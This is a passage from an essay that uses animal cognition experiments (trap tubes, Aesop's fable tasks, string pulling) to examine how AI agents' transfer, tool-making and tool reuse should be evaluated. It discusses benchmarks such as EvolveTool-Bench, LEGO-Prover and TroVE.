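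The same flaw can spoil a test for agents. Suppose an evaluator removes the checksum from a file format, and the agent's decoder still contains a function for verifying one. The leftover function does no harm, and a careful programmer might have kept it. Swapping two fields is a better change because the original decoder then gives wrong temperatures.

### Two traps and a table

In 2006 Amanda Seed and colleagues gave eight rooks a version of the trap-tube task in which a wrong choice lost the food. The tube had a trap on each side of the food, but only one of the traps could hold the food. The stick was already in place, so a bird only had to pull one end or the other. Avoiding anything that looked like a trap did not help, because there was one in each direction.

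Seven of the eight rooks learned to choose correctly within 150 trials. They could have done so by learning what the working trap looked like. In the final versions, the researchers therefore used two previously harmless traps and changed the surroundings so that one now put the food out of reach. Only one of the seven birds passed.

Alex Taylor's team tested six New Caledonian crows, three of which learned to solve a two-trap tube within 150 trials. Further tests ruled out several simple explanations for the crows' success.

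| Simple explanation | Change to the problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The crows avoided a superficial feature, such as the blue rim of the hole | Remove the feature | All three still succeeded |
| They never pulled food towards a hole | Turn the tube over | None significantly preferred either end |
| They had learned about this tube only | Offer two pieces of food on a table, one of them behind a hole | All three succeeded |
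| Crows avoid holes by nature | Give the table to eight crows that had never used the tube | None did better than chance in 20 trials |

The last result is also evidence against another explanation, that the three successful crows were simply cleverer than the rest. Half of the original six had learned the tube task. If half of all crows could solve the table task without that experience, the chance that none of eight would solve it is (1/2)⁸, or about 0.4%. What the birds learned from the tube task therefore seems to have helped them with the table task, although the two looked very different.

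The crows failed one transfer test, in which the apparatus had two holes. One had a base that would catch the food, and the other was open, so food would drop straight through. The birds didn't learn to use the open hole. Taylor interprets this to mean that they knew food is lost when it reaches a hole, but didn't understand gravity, which explains both this regularity and its exceptions.

A related experiment gave a similar result. Crows that had learned to push a platform with their beaks would drop objects on it when it was out of reach. They showed no preference between heavy objects that would work the platform and light ones that would not. They had apparently learned that something must touch the platform, but not that it must press hard enough.

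Even transfer from the tube to the table is unusual. Great apes often fail at it when they must use tools, and dogs seem to gain little from experience with related objects. In *Inhibitory Control, but Not Prolonged Object-Related Experience Appears to Affect Physical Problem-Solving*, Müller, Riemer and colleagues (2016) gave 14 young border collies a series of twelve toys, each for about a month. These toys let the dogs see the effects of gravity, support and connection. Ten other dogs had similar toys with the workings hidden, and 16 had only ordinary toys. The researchers later found no evidence that the first group did better on four physical problems, including a trap tube. Only 25 dogs took the trap-tube test, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

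Müller and colleagues found that self-control sometimes improved performance and sometimes worsened it. A dog may therefore fail a transfer test because it rushes at the food, even if it has learned something relevant.

### Demands that hide an ability

The way an animal has to use the stick can also make the task harder. Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported in 2006 that great apes did considerably better on the trap tube when they could pull the food towards themselves instead of pushing it away. The trap worked the same way in both cases.

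*The cognitive underpinnings of flexible tool use in great apes* offers a possible reason. Apes that moved food through a maze with their fingers outperformed apes that used a tool. The tool users did not learn to avoid the traps, and did about as well as apes given no information about what the traps did. Apes that had already learned to avoid traps had no trouble when they used a tool. A beginner may therefore struggle to keep track of both how the tool moves the food and how the food moves over the surface.

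Researchers have responded by simplifying the equipment. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* (Rössler and Auersperg, 2022) describes a trap-table for macaws that O'Neill and colleagues redesigned to work without tools or transparent materials.

Language models show a comparable effect. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) compares harder and easier ways of testing the same ability, such as asking a model to produce an answer or to choose one from a list. The easier format helped small models more than large ones. A small model that fails to decode an altered logger file may have worked out the new layout and then made a mistake with the command line. An evaluator can check by asking for the layout in words, or by supplying the layout and asking only for the script.

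Taylor proposes a series of tests that use similar equipment but become harder one step at a time. An animal would first have to infer the position of a hidden object, then a hidden cause such as a person behind a screen, and finally a cause that nobody can see, such as gravity. If the animal passed the early tests but failed the last, researchers could be more confident that the last inference was the obstacle. For the logger, the evaluator could first change the number of records, then the size of one field, then the order of the fields.

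### The case against more transfer tests

Povinelli now thinks that no test of this kind can show what researchers want it to show. *More Rope Tricks Reveal Why More Task Variants Will Never Lead to Strong Inferences* (Povinelli and Henley, 2020) supports this view with an experiment on seven chimpanzees. Food sat out of their reach on a sliding block with an upright peg. In some trials, a loop of rope ran around the peg, and a chimpanzee could drag the block closer by pulling the loop. In others, the rope was untied, so pulling only one end drew it off the peg, and the chimpanzee had to hold both ends to move the block.

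The chimpanzees succeeded in every trial with the loop, and five of the seven mastered the untied rope within three trials. Povinelli and Henley were impressed, but they argue that even perfect performance from the first trial would not have shown that chimpanzees have a concept of force. The chimpanzees had almost twenty years of experience with ropes and other materials, and they could notice that the block stays still when they pull one length and moves when they pull two.

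The argument also applies to many problems that don't involve ropes. A new problem has to resemble something the animal knows, or the animal could make no sense of it. But the researcher also has to assume that the problem is different enough that resemblance can't explain success. Povinelli and Henley object that no theory specifies where enough resemblance ends and enough difference begins.

Some critics call such explanations ad hoc. Povinelli and Henley reply that a mind capable of reasoning about force must also perceive ropes and movements, so one can always offer an explanation based on perception alone. In *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children*, Seed, Hanus and Call (2011) had earlier challenged the claim that other animals rely only on perceptual information.

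Povinelli and Henley have a strong case if the question is whether a chimpanzee has the concept of force. But their reply shows only that a perceptual explanation is possible, not that it is more likely. Their argument also matters less to an evaluator who only wants to know how far an agent's abilities extend. For that purpose, it is useful to know that the three crows applied something they had learned on the tube task to the table task, whether or not they thought about gravity.

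Test problems can also resemble problems in a language model's training data, and this is harder to rule out than resemblance to an animal's past experience because nobody can list everything the data contains. A report on an agent should therefore describe how the test problems differed from known ones, and should not treat a pass as proof that the agent constructed a new solution.

Povinelli and Henley also question what counts as one trial. A chimpanzee that watches a rope slide off a peg may learn several things before the trial ends. Similarly, an agent that runs its decoder forty times during one task has had forty chances to learn, so the evaluator should score its first attempt separately.

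### Four versions of one problem

The animal experiments vary the appearance and the structure of a problem. The table in Taylor's experiment looked new but posed the old problem, while the inverted tube looked much the same but worked differently. An evaluator can make four versions of the logger task by changing its appearance, its structure, both or neither.

| | Published layout | New order of fields |
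|---|---|---|
| **Published label** | The familiar format | Familiar appearance, new structure |
| **Arbitrary label** | New appearance, familiar structure | Both new |

Let *p*(label, layout) be the share of runs in which the agent's first decoder works. The effect of losing the familiar label is

*p*(old, old) − *p*(new, old).

This value should be large for an agent that relies on the label to recall a decoder and near zero for one that reads the layout from the bytes.

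It would be natural to measure the effect of a new structure in the same way, by subtracting *p*(old, new) from *p*(old, old). But a new layout may be harder for any agent, whether or not it remembers the published one. The version in which both are new has the same difficult layout without the misleading label. The harm done by the familiar label is therefore

*p*(new, new) − *p*(old, new).

Here are invented results for two agents, with 100 runs of each version.

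| | Familiar format | New label only | New layout only | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95% | 60% | 25% | 50% |
| Agent B | 95% | 92% | 50% | 50% |

Agent A scores 35 percentage points lower without the familiar label, but when the layout is new, it scores 25 points lower with the label than without it. It seems to retrieve the published decoder whenever it sees the label. For agent B, these differences are 3 and 0 points. An evaluator who had run only the first and third versions would have seen B's score fall by 45 points and might have blamed memory, when B actually finds the new layout hard. With 100 runs of each version, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 14 points.

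Rane and colleagues' transitive inference experiment, described earlier, fits this scheme. GPT-4o did 14 points worse with animals in reverse order of size than with random strings, which have no familiar order. The familiar names seem to have misled it.

As with the disguised Django bug, an agent that succeeds with a new label and the old layout may still be retrieving a known solution, because it may recognise the layout from the bytes. Success with the old label and a new layout is better evidence that the agent constructed the solution, provided that the new layout is not a common one.

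### Trap tubes and alphabets for machines

In *Reasoning and Generalization in RL* (2019), Wenke, Saunders and colleagues built a trap tube for reinforcement learning agents, which start with random actions and repeat those that earn a reward. The tube was part of a 12-by-12 grid. An agent had to use a movable tool to reach the food within 50 steps.

Agents that also earned a reward for exploring learned the basic task in all five training runs, after about 100,000 attempts on average. Agents without that reward never learned it. The researchers then altered the objects' positions and shapes, their colours, or which object looked like the tool. The agents failed every altered version, except when the random changes reproduced the original.

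The agents clearly failed to transfer, but they had practised on a single fixed layout and could succeed by repeating one sequence of moves. When Wenke and colleagues trained agents on a mixture of altered versions, the best method solved 40% of tasks in which only the tool's appearance could change. That figure overstates transfer, because the random choice of appearance sometimes left the tool unchanged. These agents had no prior repertoire, whereas a language model has been trained on text about tubes, traps and sticks before its test.

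Letter-string analogies are better suited to language models. In a typical problem, "abc" changes to "abd", and the task is to change "pqrs" in the same way. The expected answer is "pqrt", since the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. In a 2023 study, GPT-3 matched or surpassed people on most tests in a set of analogy tests that included these problems.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then altered the alphabet. In one version they reordered some of the letters, which changed the alphabet's structure but kept its familiar appearance. For example, if "e" and "m" trade places, "e" comes after "l", so "ijkl" should change to "ijke". A solver that relies on the ordinary alphabet will answer "ijkm". In another version they replaced the letters with symbols such as % and &. These look new, but the solver still has to find the next item in a list.

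Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* reports that people did about as well on both altered versions as on the originals, but the GPT models did substantially worse. Lewis and Mitchell found a similar pattern in most of their other tests, which used grids of digits and short stories.

The original study's team, led by Taylor Webb, replied in 2024 that GPT-4 could solve the altered problems if it could write and run code. They argued that the models could work out the analogy but had trouble counting positions in an unfamiliar list. This resembles the result for the apes that did better when they could pull. It also matters for tool-making, because an agent that writes a short program to look up the next letter has made a tool for a task it does poorly on its own.

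These models are all old by 2026 standards. The disguised code projects described earlier are a more recent test that gives a familiar structure a new appearance, and models did worse there too.

Another test could use the visual puzzles that Mitchell's group gave to o3 and other reasoning models in 2025. The models received each picture as a grid of digits, with 1 for blue, 2 for red and so on. The digits were arbitrary, but Mitchell notes that the models did not handle them quite as people handle colours. An evaluator could reassign the digits so that 1 stands for red. A solver that attends to shapes would still give the same picture, but one that uses a rule such as "keep the largest number" would not.

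### Whether the tool itself transfers

In all these tests the subject can respond to a new problem in a new way, but a stored tool has to work on new problems without being changed. An evaluator can check whether it does by running the saved script on *held-out inputs*, which the agent did not see when it made the tool.

An agent's ability to make tools can differ from the quality of the tools it produces. One agent might transfer its skill to every format it meets, writing a correct decoder each time, but hard-code the sample file's record count, so that each decoder fails on the next folder. Another agent might recall a mature public decoder that handles every file of its type, but be unable to decode a new format. A tool's success on held-out inputs is therefore evidence that the tool is useful, but not that the agent constructed it.

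*EvolveTool-Bench* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) evaluates both the tasks an agent completes and the tools it leaves behind. Its tasks come in sessions of eleven, and each task has one of six roles.

| Role | Tasks per session | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 3 | Use tools that the benchmark supplies |
| Gap | 2 | Do something that needs a new tool |
| Variant | 2 | Solve a variation, where it could reuse a tool or write another |
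| Compose | 1 | Combine tools |
| Regress | 1 | Show that an earlier ability still works |
| Adversarial | 2 | Handle awkward or unusual input |

Many of the tasks use file formats that models should not know from training. In the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked through eight sessions three times with each of three toolmaking methods. The first method wrote each tool without testing it. The second adapted CREATOR, and the third adapted ToolMaker, which diagnoses faults and rewrites its code.

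The agents left 222 tools. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy ran each on 10 to 22 held-out inputs, some ordinary and some designed to cause trouble. They found that 215 of the tools (96.8%) gave no correct answers. The other seven were among the 84 tools from the CREATOR-style method. All 119 untested tools and all 19 ToolMaker-style tools scored zero.

In the same sessions, the agents completed 31% to 34% of the tasks. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy attribute the contrast to the difference in inputs. Each task checks the agent's answer for only one input, so a tool fitted to that input can pass. The held-out tests cover everything the tool is supposed to do. In a separate trial with a larger model, Claude Sonnet, the agent completed 95% of a session in which it relied on one decoder, and that decoder failed every held-out test.

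A simpler explanation for the main experiment is that Haiku may have solved many tasks without depending on its own tools, in which case their faults would hardly affect the completion rate. Haiku completed about 34% of the tasks when it had only the seed tools, so making new ones brought no visible benefit. Roughly two-thirds of the calls to stored tools came in tasks that Haiku failed. It failed about two-thirds of all tasks, so this is the share one would expect if reusing a tool made no difference.

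The completion rate also depends heavily on what counts as completion. In an earlier version of the paper, Haiku completed 66.7% of tasks with the seed tools alone. That version covered all 99 tasks, while the later one counts only 51 whose answers a program can check reliably. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy warn that judging the remaining answers by their length or plausibility can inflate the score.

### Wrong logic or a mismatched interface

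A tool can score zero because its logic is wrong or because the test's input or output format differs from the tool's. A decoder that returns the correct values with temperature before time will fail every test that expects time first. The two faults need different fixes, since an agent can correct a format mismatch with a line or two of code.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy give several reasons to think their tests are fair. They wrote the tests before any agent made a tool. Their own hand-written tools pass every test for all 16 abilities in the benchmark. Haiku also made a perfect tool in each of its three attempts at one ability, checking records against a set of rules.

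These checks show that the tests can be passed, but they do not rule out a mismatch between the form of answer the tests expect and the form Haiku's tools produce. People who write both the tests and the reference tools know which form the answers should take. The few successful tools show that Haiku sometimes chose a suitable form, but it may not have done so in the other 215 cases.

The scoring could also penalise useful tools. When a task involves several abilities, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy test each tool made for that task against all of them. An agent might write one function to check a file for damage and another to decode it. The checking function could fail every decoding test even if it detects damage correctly.

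Two tools from the Sonnet trial illustrate the problem. One computes a standard message authentication code, which Python's built-in library can do in one line, yet the tool got no held-out answers right. The other computes a checksum and returns −1 unless its input is raw bytes. If the tests supplied the data as text, it would return −1 every time, even if its arithmetic were correct. The supplement prints only part of each function, so readers cannot tell whether the logic was sound.

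The checksum tool also shows how an average score can be misleading. The benchmark scores each tool from 0 to 1 on correctness, robustness, generality and code quality. Generality here means that the tool returns valid output for held-out inputs, whether or not the output is correct. The checksum tool scored 0 for correctness and 1 for each of the other three, so its average was 0.75, which is above the benchmark's pass mark of 0.5.

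Kaliyev and Maryanskyy emphasise that the 222 tools run without crashing and return wrong values. But the average robustness score was only about 0.53, and a tool that catches its own errors will return a value even when it can't read the input. The zero scores also suggest a mismatched interface, which would make every answer wrong, whereas a tool fitted too closely to one example should still get a few similar inputs right. They don't prove that the interface is at fault, because a decoder that misreads the start of each file would also get every answer wrong. The share of tools with faulty logic could be well below 96.8%.

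An evaluator can separate the two faults by specifying the input and output in the task. If the tools already exist, a programmer who has not seen the expected answers can write a small adapter for each one, and the evaluator can rerun the tests. Xia and colleagues make a similar distinction when they compare benchmarks. They list the ability to write a tool's schema (a formal description of its inputs and outputs) separately from held-out tests of what the tool computes.

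Even with a perfect interface, the result would apply only to one small model from 2025 in eight sessions. Many of the 222 tools come from repeated attempts at the same tasks, so they are not independent evidence. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy also caution that their versions of CREATOR and ToolMaker lack the reference tests or code repositories that the original systems relied on. In the Sonnet trial, several tools passed half of their held-out tests, so a stronger model may produce fewer scores of zero. The benchmark's code is public, and running it on a current model with fixed interfaces would show how many tools still score zero.

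## Separating understanding from trial and error

A subject can pass a transfer test by trying one thing after another until something works. The crows that learned the two-trap tube had up to 150 trials, and they could learn from each piece of food they won or lost. An agent that runs its decoder, reads the error and edits the code gets similar feedback. Researchers who study birds have argued about this problem since 2009, mostly over one task.

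### The crow and the pitcher

In one of Aesop's fables, a thirsty crow drops stones into a half-full pitcher until it can reach the water. Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery, whose rooks had bent wire into hooks, turned this into an experiment. They floated a worm out of reach in a clear tube of water and put a pile of stones beside the tube. All four rooks dropped in stones until they could reach the worm, but they had already learned in an earlier study to drop stones down a dry tube.

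New Caledonian crows needed more help. In *New Caledonian Crows Learn the Functional Properties of Novel Tool Types* (2011), Taylor, Elliffe and colleagues gave four crows five trials each, and none dropped a stone. The researchers then put stones on a platform beside the top of the tube, where a bird reaching for the food would knock them in. After an average of about twelve such accidents, the crows began dropping stones on purpose.

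Later tests offered a choice between two objects or two tubes, only one of which would raise the food efficiently. *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement* (Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues, 2014) and *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances* (Logan, Jelbert and colleagues, 2014) report much the same series of tests on wild-caught crows. The table gives the share of drops that went to the better option over 20 trials.

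| Choice | Better option | Jelbert and colleagues | Logan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube of water or tube of sand | Water | 76% | 74% |
| Sinking or floating object | Sinking | 88% | 85% |
| Solid or hollow object | Solid | 89% | 95% |
| Narrow or wide tube, equal water levels | Narrow | 39% | 64% |
| Narrow tube with low water or wide tube with high water | Wide | 87% | 79% |
| U-shaped tube | The connected side | 49% | 47% |

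The 39% looks worse than it is, because a crow needed about seven objects to get the food from the wide tube and only two from the narrow one. A bird that chose between them at random would still drop more objects into the wide tube. These crows had twelve objects, enough to succeed with either tube. Logan and colleagues supplied only four, enough for only the narrow tube, and four of their six crows came to prefer it. Three of those four then switched to the wide tube when the narrow one held too little water. An agent with a generous budget may likewise have no reason to look for an efficient solution.

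In the U-tube test, the food floats in a middle tube that is too narrow for stones. A wider tube stands on each side, and a hidden pipe connects one of them to the middle. Coloured marks distinguish the two sides, so a bird can succeed by learning which colour to choose. Jelbert and colleagues suggest that their crows failed because they had some understanding of water, which made it hard to learn that a stone dropped in one tube lifts food in another. But the crows may have failed for other reasons, such as having to watch two places at once or the tubes being closer together than in the other tests.

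Logan and colleagues moved the two sides apart, and one of five crows, Kitty, learned to use the connected side. When they removed the colours and exposed the pipe, all five crows chose at random, so Kitty had probably learned the colour rather than the connection. But the birds rarely bent down to look at the pipe, so we can't tell from this test whether they would have understood it.

### Rewards that follow an arbitrary rule

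If crows solve these tasks by association alone, they should learn just as quickly when the link between object and food makes no physical sense. To test this, Taylor and colleagues hid food in one of two identical tubes, always with a large stone in front of the tube with food and a small stone in front of the other. The crows chose the tube with food in 46% of 20 trials, although they had used large stones for 88% of their first 20 drops in the water task. Taylor and colleagues concluded that simple association could not explain the birds' success with water.

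But the two tasks also differ in their feedback. Each large stone dropped into the water visibly lifts the food, and this often happens several times in a trial, whereas a search produces a single result. *Performance in Object-Choice Aesop's Fable Tasks Are Influenced by Object Biases* (Miller, Jelbert and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier study in which Eurasian jays learned to prefer one tube when a hidden experimenter moved the food closer after each correct drop, but failed other arbitrary tasks in which the food did not gradually approach. The jays may therefore have needed visible progress more than a mechanism that made physical sense.

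### Preferences from before the test

Animals may also succeed because they prefer certain objects. Logan and colleagues offered solid and hollow objects of equal weight to crows that had to collapse a platform. Both kinds worked equally well, but the crows chose solid objects 95% of the time.

Miller and colleagues tested this *object bias*. They first rewarded five crows for dropping any object into an empty tube, and 29 of the 30 first choices were sinking objects. They then rewarded only floating objects until the crows preferred those, and gave the crows the water task. Sinking objects made up 24% of the crows' drops on the first trial, 31% over the first five trials and 61% over all 30. In the two earlier studies, crows without this training had chosen sinking objects in 71% of drops over the first five trials. Children aged five to nine chose them in 80%, and training some of the children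 to prefer floating objects made no significant difference.

The crows may have known their choices were wrong but been unable to suppress a newly trained habit. The count also overstates their errors somewhat, because a bird could fish out a floating object and drop it again, and each drop counted. Even so, the earlier crows' quick success depended a good deal on which objects they already liked to pick up.

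A second experiment tested whether crows chose objects by past reward or by function. Four crows dropped sinking cubes into a leaking tube, so the food never came within reach. They also dropped floating balls into a tube that the experimenter visibly filled with water from a syringe, which brought the food within reach. When they then had both kinds of object and an ordinary tube of water, they dropped floating balls 49 times and sinking cubes three times on the first trial. Loissel, Cheke and Clayton (2018), in *Exploring the relative contributions of reward-history and functionality information to children’s acquisition*, used a similar design with 184 children. Function influenced the children's choices more with age and was the main influence by seven, but only about a third of ten-year-olds relied on it exclusively.

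An evaluator could give an agent the same kind of misleading experience. For example, a decoder with the right layout might fail because the disk is full, while one with the wrong layout passes because the checker accepts any number between −50 and 50. The evaluator then fixes both faults and supplies a new folder. An agent that considers why each decoder failed or passed should return to the first one, while an agent that repeats whatever succeeded will start from the second.

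### First attempts

The simplest way to exclude learning during a test is to count only the first attempt. In Logan and colleagues' first three experiments, 15 of the crows' 17 first choices were correct. In the experiments on tube width, only five of ten first choices were correct, so the crows that eventually preferred the correct tube had probably learned to do so during the test.

Loissel and colleagues explain why both success and failure on a first trial are hard to interpret. A subject that succeeds immediately may be generalising from something similar it has done before, as the crows' preference for solid objects suggests. A subject that fails may just lack the relevant knowledge, which a single trial gives it no chance to acquire. In *How Do Children Solve Aesop's Fable?* and in Miller and colleagues' replication, children aged five to seven typically needed a few trials to learn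 to choose sinking objects, whereas those aged eight and over chose correctly from the first. The older children may reason better, or they may have more experience of dropping things into water.

For agents too, a high first-attempt score rules out learning from the test's feedback but not retrieval. An attempt is also harder to define for agents. An agent can write a single script that tries every layout and keeps the one with the most plausible temperatures, or it can work through several layouts in its reasoning before it runs anything. The evaluator should therefore count both the layouts the agent tests and its code runs.

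### Learning curves

In *'Aesop's fable' experiments demonstrate trial-and-error learning in birds, but no causal understanding*, Ghirlanda and Lind (2017) reanalysed 23,928 choices by 36 birds. They point out that the usual statistics mix a bird's initial performance with what it learns during the experiment. When they separated the two, they found clear evidence of learning in many tasks and of an initial preference in only a few.

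Hennefield, Hwang and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-analytic techniques reveal that corvid causal reasoning in the Aesop’s Fable paradigm*, went further and treated each dropped object as a chance to learn, since a trial could contain up to 17 drops. In their model, a bird's odds of choosing the better option after *n* drops are

*a* × *r*ⁿ,

where *a* is the odds at the start and *r* is the factor by which each drop multiplies them. The last two columns below convert the odds into probabilities for a typical bird.

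| Choice | *a* | *r* | Correct at the start | Correct after 63 drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water or sand | 0.53 | 1.04 | 35% | 86% |
| Sinking or floating | 1.23 | 1.05 | 55% | 96% |
| Solid or hollow | 57 | 1.01 | 98% | 99% |

The starting figures for the first two tasks are very uncertain, and neither differs significantly from chance. The shapes of the curves are more informative. Birds gradually learned to choose water and sinking objects, but they preferred solid objects from the beginning and had almost nothing left to learn. Averaged over 20 trials, both patterns would look like success.

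Hennefield and colleagues also report that birds learned from success but not from failure. After a bird dropped a stone into water, the odds were 5 to 1 that the next stone would also go into water. After a drop into sand, the odds of switching to water were about 2 to 3. They consider this hard to reconcile with reasoning about volume or displacement, because a bird that understood the task should learn from a stone that has no effect. But a bird may also repeat a choice because it is already standing beside that tube.

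Their claim that nothing carried over from one task to the next is weaker. When they left out the tasks that most birds failed, the odds of a correct choice rose by 43% with each later position in the task order. This fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), so some transfer remains possible.

The number of attempts an agent needs can be equally informative. Suppose a record has four fields of different types, which can appear in 24 orders. An agent that tries these orders at random without repeating any will need 12.5 attempts on average. If each result lets it rule out half of the remaining orders, it will need about five at most. An agent that consistently succeeds on its second attempt, with the fields in a new random order each time, must be getting most of its information from the bytes.

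### Pulling string through a hole

An experimenter can also remove the feedback that trial and error depends on. When food hangs from a perch on a string, some birds pull up a length of string, hold it down with a foot and pull again until they reach the food. They can do this within seconds of first touching the string, so some researchers credited them with insight. The rival explanation is that the bird keeps pulling because it sees the food get closer with each pull.

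Taylor, Medina and colleagues (2010), in *An Investigation into the Cognition Behind Spontaneous String Pulling*, first gave four New Caledonian crows the ordinary string-pulling problem, which three solved on the first trial. They then hung the string through a 3 cm hole in a board, so that a crow could see the food only from directly above. The crows stepped on the string after 96% of their pulls before the change and 56% afterwards, when they also made ten times as many errors. With the board in place, 9% of their attempts went wrong when they looked down the hole first, compared with 63% when they did not.

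Four other crows had never pulled string before they were given the board, and only one of them solved the problem. Her technique improved gradually over her successful trials, as one would expect from trial and error. Another four inexperienced crows could see the food from the side in a mirror. Two of them solved the problem, with about as few errors as the experienced birds.

All four experienced crows got worse, but the p-value was 0.0625. This is the lowest value the test can give with four birds, because the chance that all four would change in the predicted direction is (1/2)⁴. It is also unclear how well a bird with insight should have done, since someone who knows how to thread a needle will still do it badly in the dark. A drop in performance shows that the subject uses feedback, but not that it has no plan. Continued success without feedback is easier to interpret, and *Young children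 do not require perceptual-motor feedback to solve Aesop's Fable tasks* reports such a result in its title.

### Agents without execution feedback

For an agent, the equivalent of the board is a harness that lets it inspect the logger files but not run its decoder. Even a good programmer makes slips that a single run would reveal, so the evaluator should check whether a failed script gets the file layout wrong or is only missing a bracket.

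Comparing one attempt with many raises a further difficulty, because extra attempts help even an agent that learns nothing from them. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p* = 0.2, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 89%. The evaluator has to calculate this chance separately for each task, because tasks with different values of *p* can have the same average. If *p* is 0.4 for half of the tasks and zero for the rest, the average is still 0.2, but ten attempts will solve only about 50% of the tasks.

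An evaluator can find out what feedback contributes by varying it while holding the number of attempts and the computing budget fixed. These invented results are for two agents, with 100 runs in each condition.

| Condition | Agent A succeeds | Agent B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 20% | 20% |
| Ten attempts, each from a fresh start | 60% | 60% |
| Ten attempts, each followed only by "failed" | 62% | 66% |
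| Ten attempts with full error messages | 64% | 90% |
| Ten attempts with error messages from another run | 61% | 45% |

Agent A benefits from more attempts but hardly uses the messages. Agent B uses them, so it does better with accurate messages and worse with false ones. The false-message condition is a useful check because a long message might help merely by prompting the agent to think again. A small drop in that condition does not prove that an agent ignores messages in general, since a cautious agent might compare the false messages with the bytes and learn to ignore them.

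Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's benchmark offers weak evidence that feedback helps a real agent. The few tools that gave any correct answers on held-out cases all came from a method that included testing. But the methods also differed in other ways, and the possible interface mismatch would affect all of them.

### Mistakes as evidence

*Signature testing* looks for mistakes that one mechanism would produce and another would not. *How Insightful Is 'Insight'?* (Neilands, Jelbert and colleagues, 2016) applied it to the task described earlier, in which crows drop objects on a platform they can't reach. A crow that understands force should choose heavy objects, while one that has learned only that contact matters should ignore weight.

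Twelve crows practised pushing the platform and then had a choice between 15-gram blocks, which were heavy enough to work, and 1-gram blocks, which were not. Only two crows dropped any without further training. One dropped 22 light blocks and 12 heavy ones over ten trials. The other dropped a single light block, got nothing and stopped.

This pattern could also arise if crows cannot tell the blocks apart. Neilands and colleagues therefore trained the crows that had not completed the experiment to drop stones, and these birds then picked a heavy block first in 125 of 140 trials. They could evidently tell the blocks apart, though they may have preferred the heavy ones because they felt more like the training stones. The conclusion about untrained crows is based almost entirely on one bird.

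Evaluators can run such a test on far more subjects. Suppose each logger record contains two temperatures, one from the probe and one from the device's own casing, and the user wants the probe's. Both look reasonable on a chart. An agent that shifts its decoder along the record until the numbers look right will often stop at the casing temperature if that comes first. An agent that accounts for every byte should notice both temperatures and look for a way to tell them apart. As with the crows, the evaluator needs to check that the agent can distinguish the two fields when someone points them out.

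### Trial and error as a skill

People who understand a problem still use trial and error, although the debate about crows can give the impression that it is used only when understanding is absent. Engineers build prototypes and programmers run unfinished code to see what goes wrong. If one run would settle a question about byte order, a programmer should run the code rather than spend an hour reasoning about it.

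Trial and error can also be done well or badly. Taylor and colleagues note in the string-pulling study that only 6% of goldfinches and 35% of siskins solved the ordinary problem within an hour, although all these species can learn from rewards. If crows also rely on feedback, they are much quicker to notice which of their actions help. An agent likewise needs some knowledge to recognise a wrong result and guess its cause, as in the logger story, so a decoder it reaches by trial and error can count as construction.

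The distinction matters more when an agent has to work without reliable feedback. An agent that needs ten attempts is adequate for drawing a chart, since a failed decoder wastes only a few seconds, but it is a poor choice for writing a script that permanently deletes duplicate medical records, where the first run may delete the wrong ones. Trial and error also depends on how well the agent checks its results. If it stops as soon as the temperatures look plausible, it may save a decoder that works for one folder and misreads the next without raising an error.

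## Checking whether stored tools are reused and whether reuse helps

A saved decoder is useful only if the agent finds it again and running it helps. Researchers usually test this by comparing the accuracy of an agent that has a library with that of a simpler agent without one. A higher score doesn't show that the library helped, because an agent that builds a library may also make more calls to the model, break problems into parts, check its code and read more text before it answers. Any of these could raise its accuracy even if it never opened a stored tool. Accuracy can also misrepresent the quality of the library. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) point out in *Library Learning Doesn't* that a strong model can ignore a useless library and a weak one can fail with an excellent library.

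Looking for the reuse itself is therefore better. *Direct reuse* means calling or copying a stored tool unchanged in a later task. *Soft reuse* means using a stored tool as an example to adapt, as a programmer might start a new decoder from a copy of an old one. Soft reuse is harder to detect because the new code may share only fragments with the old.

### LEGO-Prover and TroVE

*LEGO-Prover* (2023) describes a system that turns proofs in ordinary mathematical language into formal proofs that the program Isabelle can check. Its tools are lemmas, small proved statements that can serve as steps in larger proofs. One part of the system, the prover, breaks an informal proof into steps and lists lemmas that might help. It then retrieves similar lemmas from a library and prompts ChatGPT to write the formal proof. The system adds lemmas that Isabelle accepts to the library and the statements of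 failed ones to a list of requests. Meanwhile, a second part, the evolver, tries to prove the requested lemmas and rewrites stored ones so they apply more widely.

LEGO-Prover made 100 attempts at each problem in miniF2F, a set of 488 problems at the level of high-school competitions. Working from human-written proofs, it solved 50.0% of the 244 test problems, compared with 45.5% for the best earlier result. It collected more than 20,000 lemmas. In an *ablation*, which removes one component of a system to see whether performance depends on it, success was 50.4% with the growing library and 47.1% without it.

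In *TroVE*, Wang, Neubig and Fried (2024) had a small open model, CodeLlama 7B, answer a stream of questions by writing Python programs. The model writes 15 programs for each question. Five import a function from a library of saved functions, five create a new function, and five use only ordinary Python. TroVE runs them all, takes the most common answer, and breaks ties in favour of the simplest program. If the winning program contains a new function, TroVE adds that function to the library. Periodically, it deletes functions used fewer than ½ log₁₀ *n* times after *n* questions. After 1,000 questions this threshold is 1.5, so a function must have been used at least twice to be kept.

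On 3,201 questions from the MATH benchmark, TroVE's reported accuracy was 20%, compared with 12% for a baseline that used only ordinary Python.

### Looking for reuse in the logs

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues searched LEGO-Prover's published logs, which cover the final attempts at the problems it solved in four runs. Only 1,233 of the more than 20,000 lemmas appeared in the prover's input for these attempts. Just one lemma appeared word for word in two solutions, so the system reused it once. They also searched for the lemmas' names, to allow for small edits such as an added comment. Six names appeared in two solutions, and none appeared in three.

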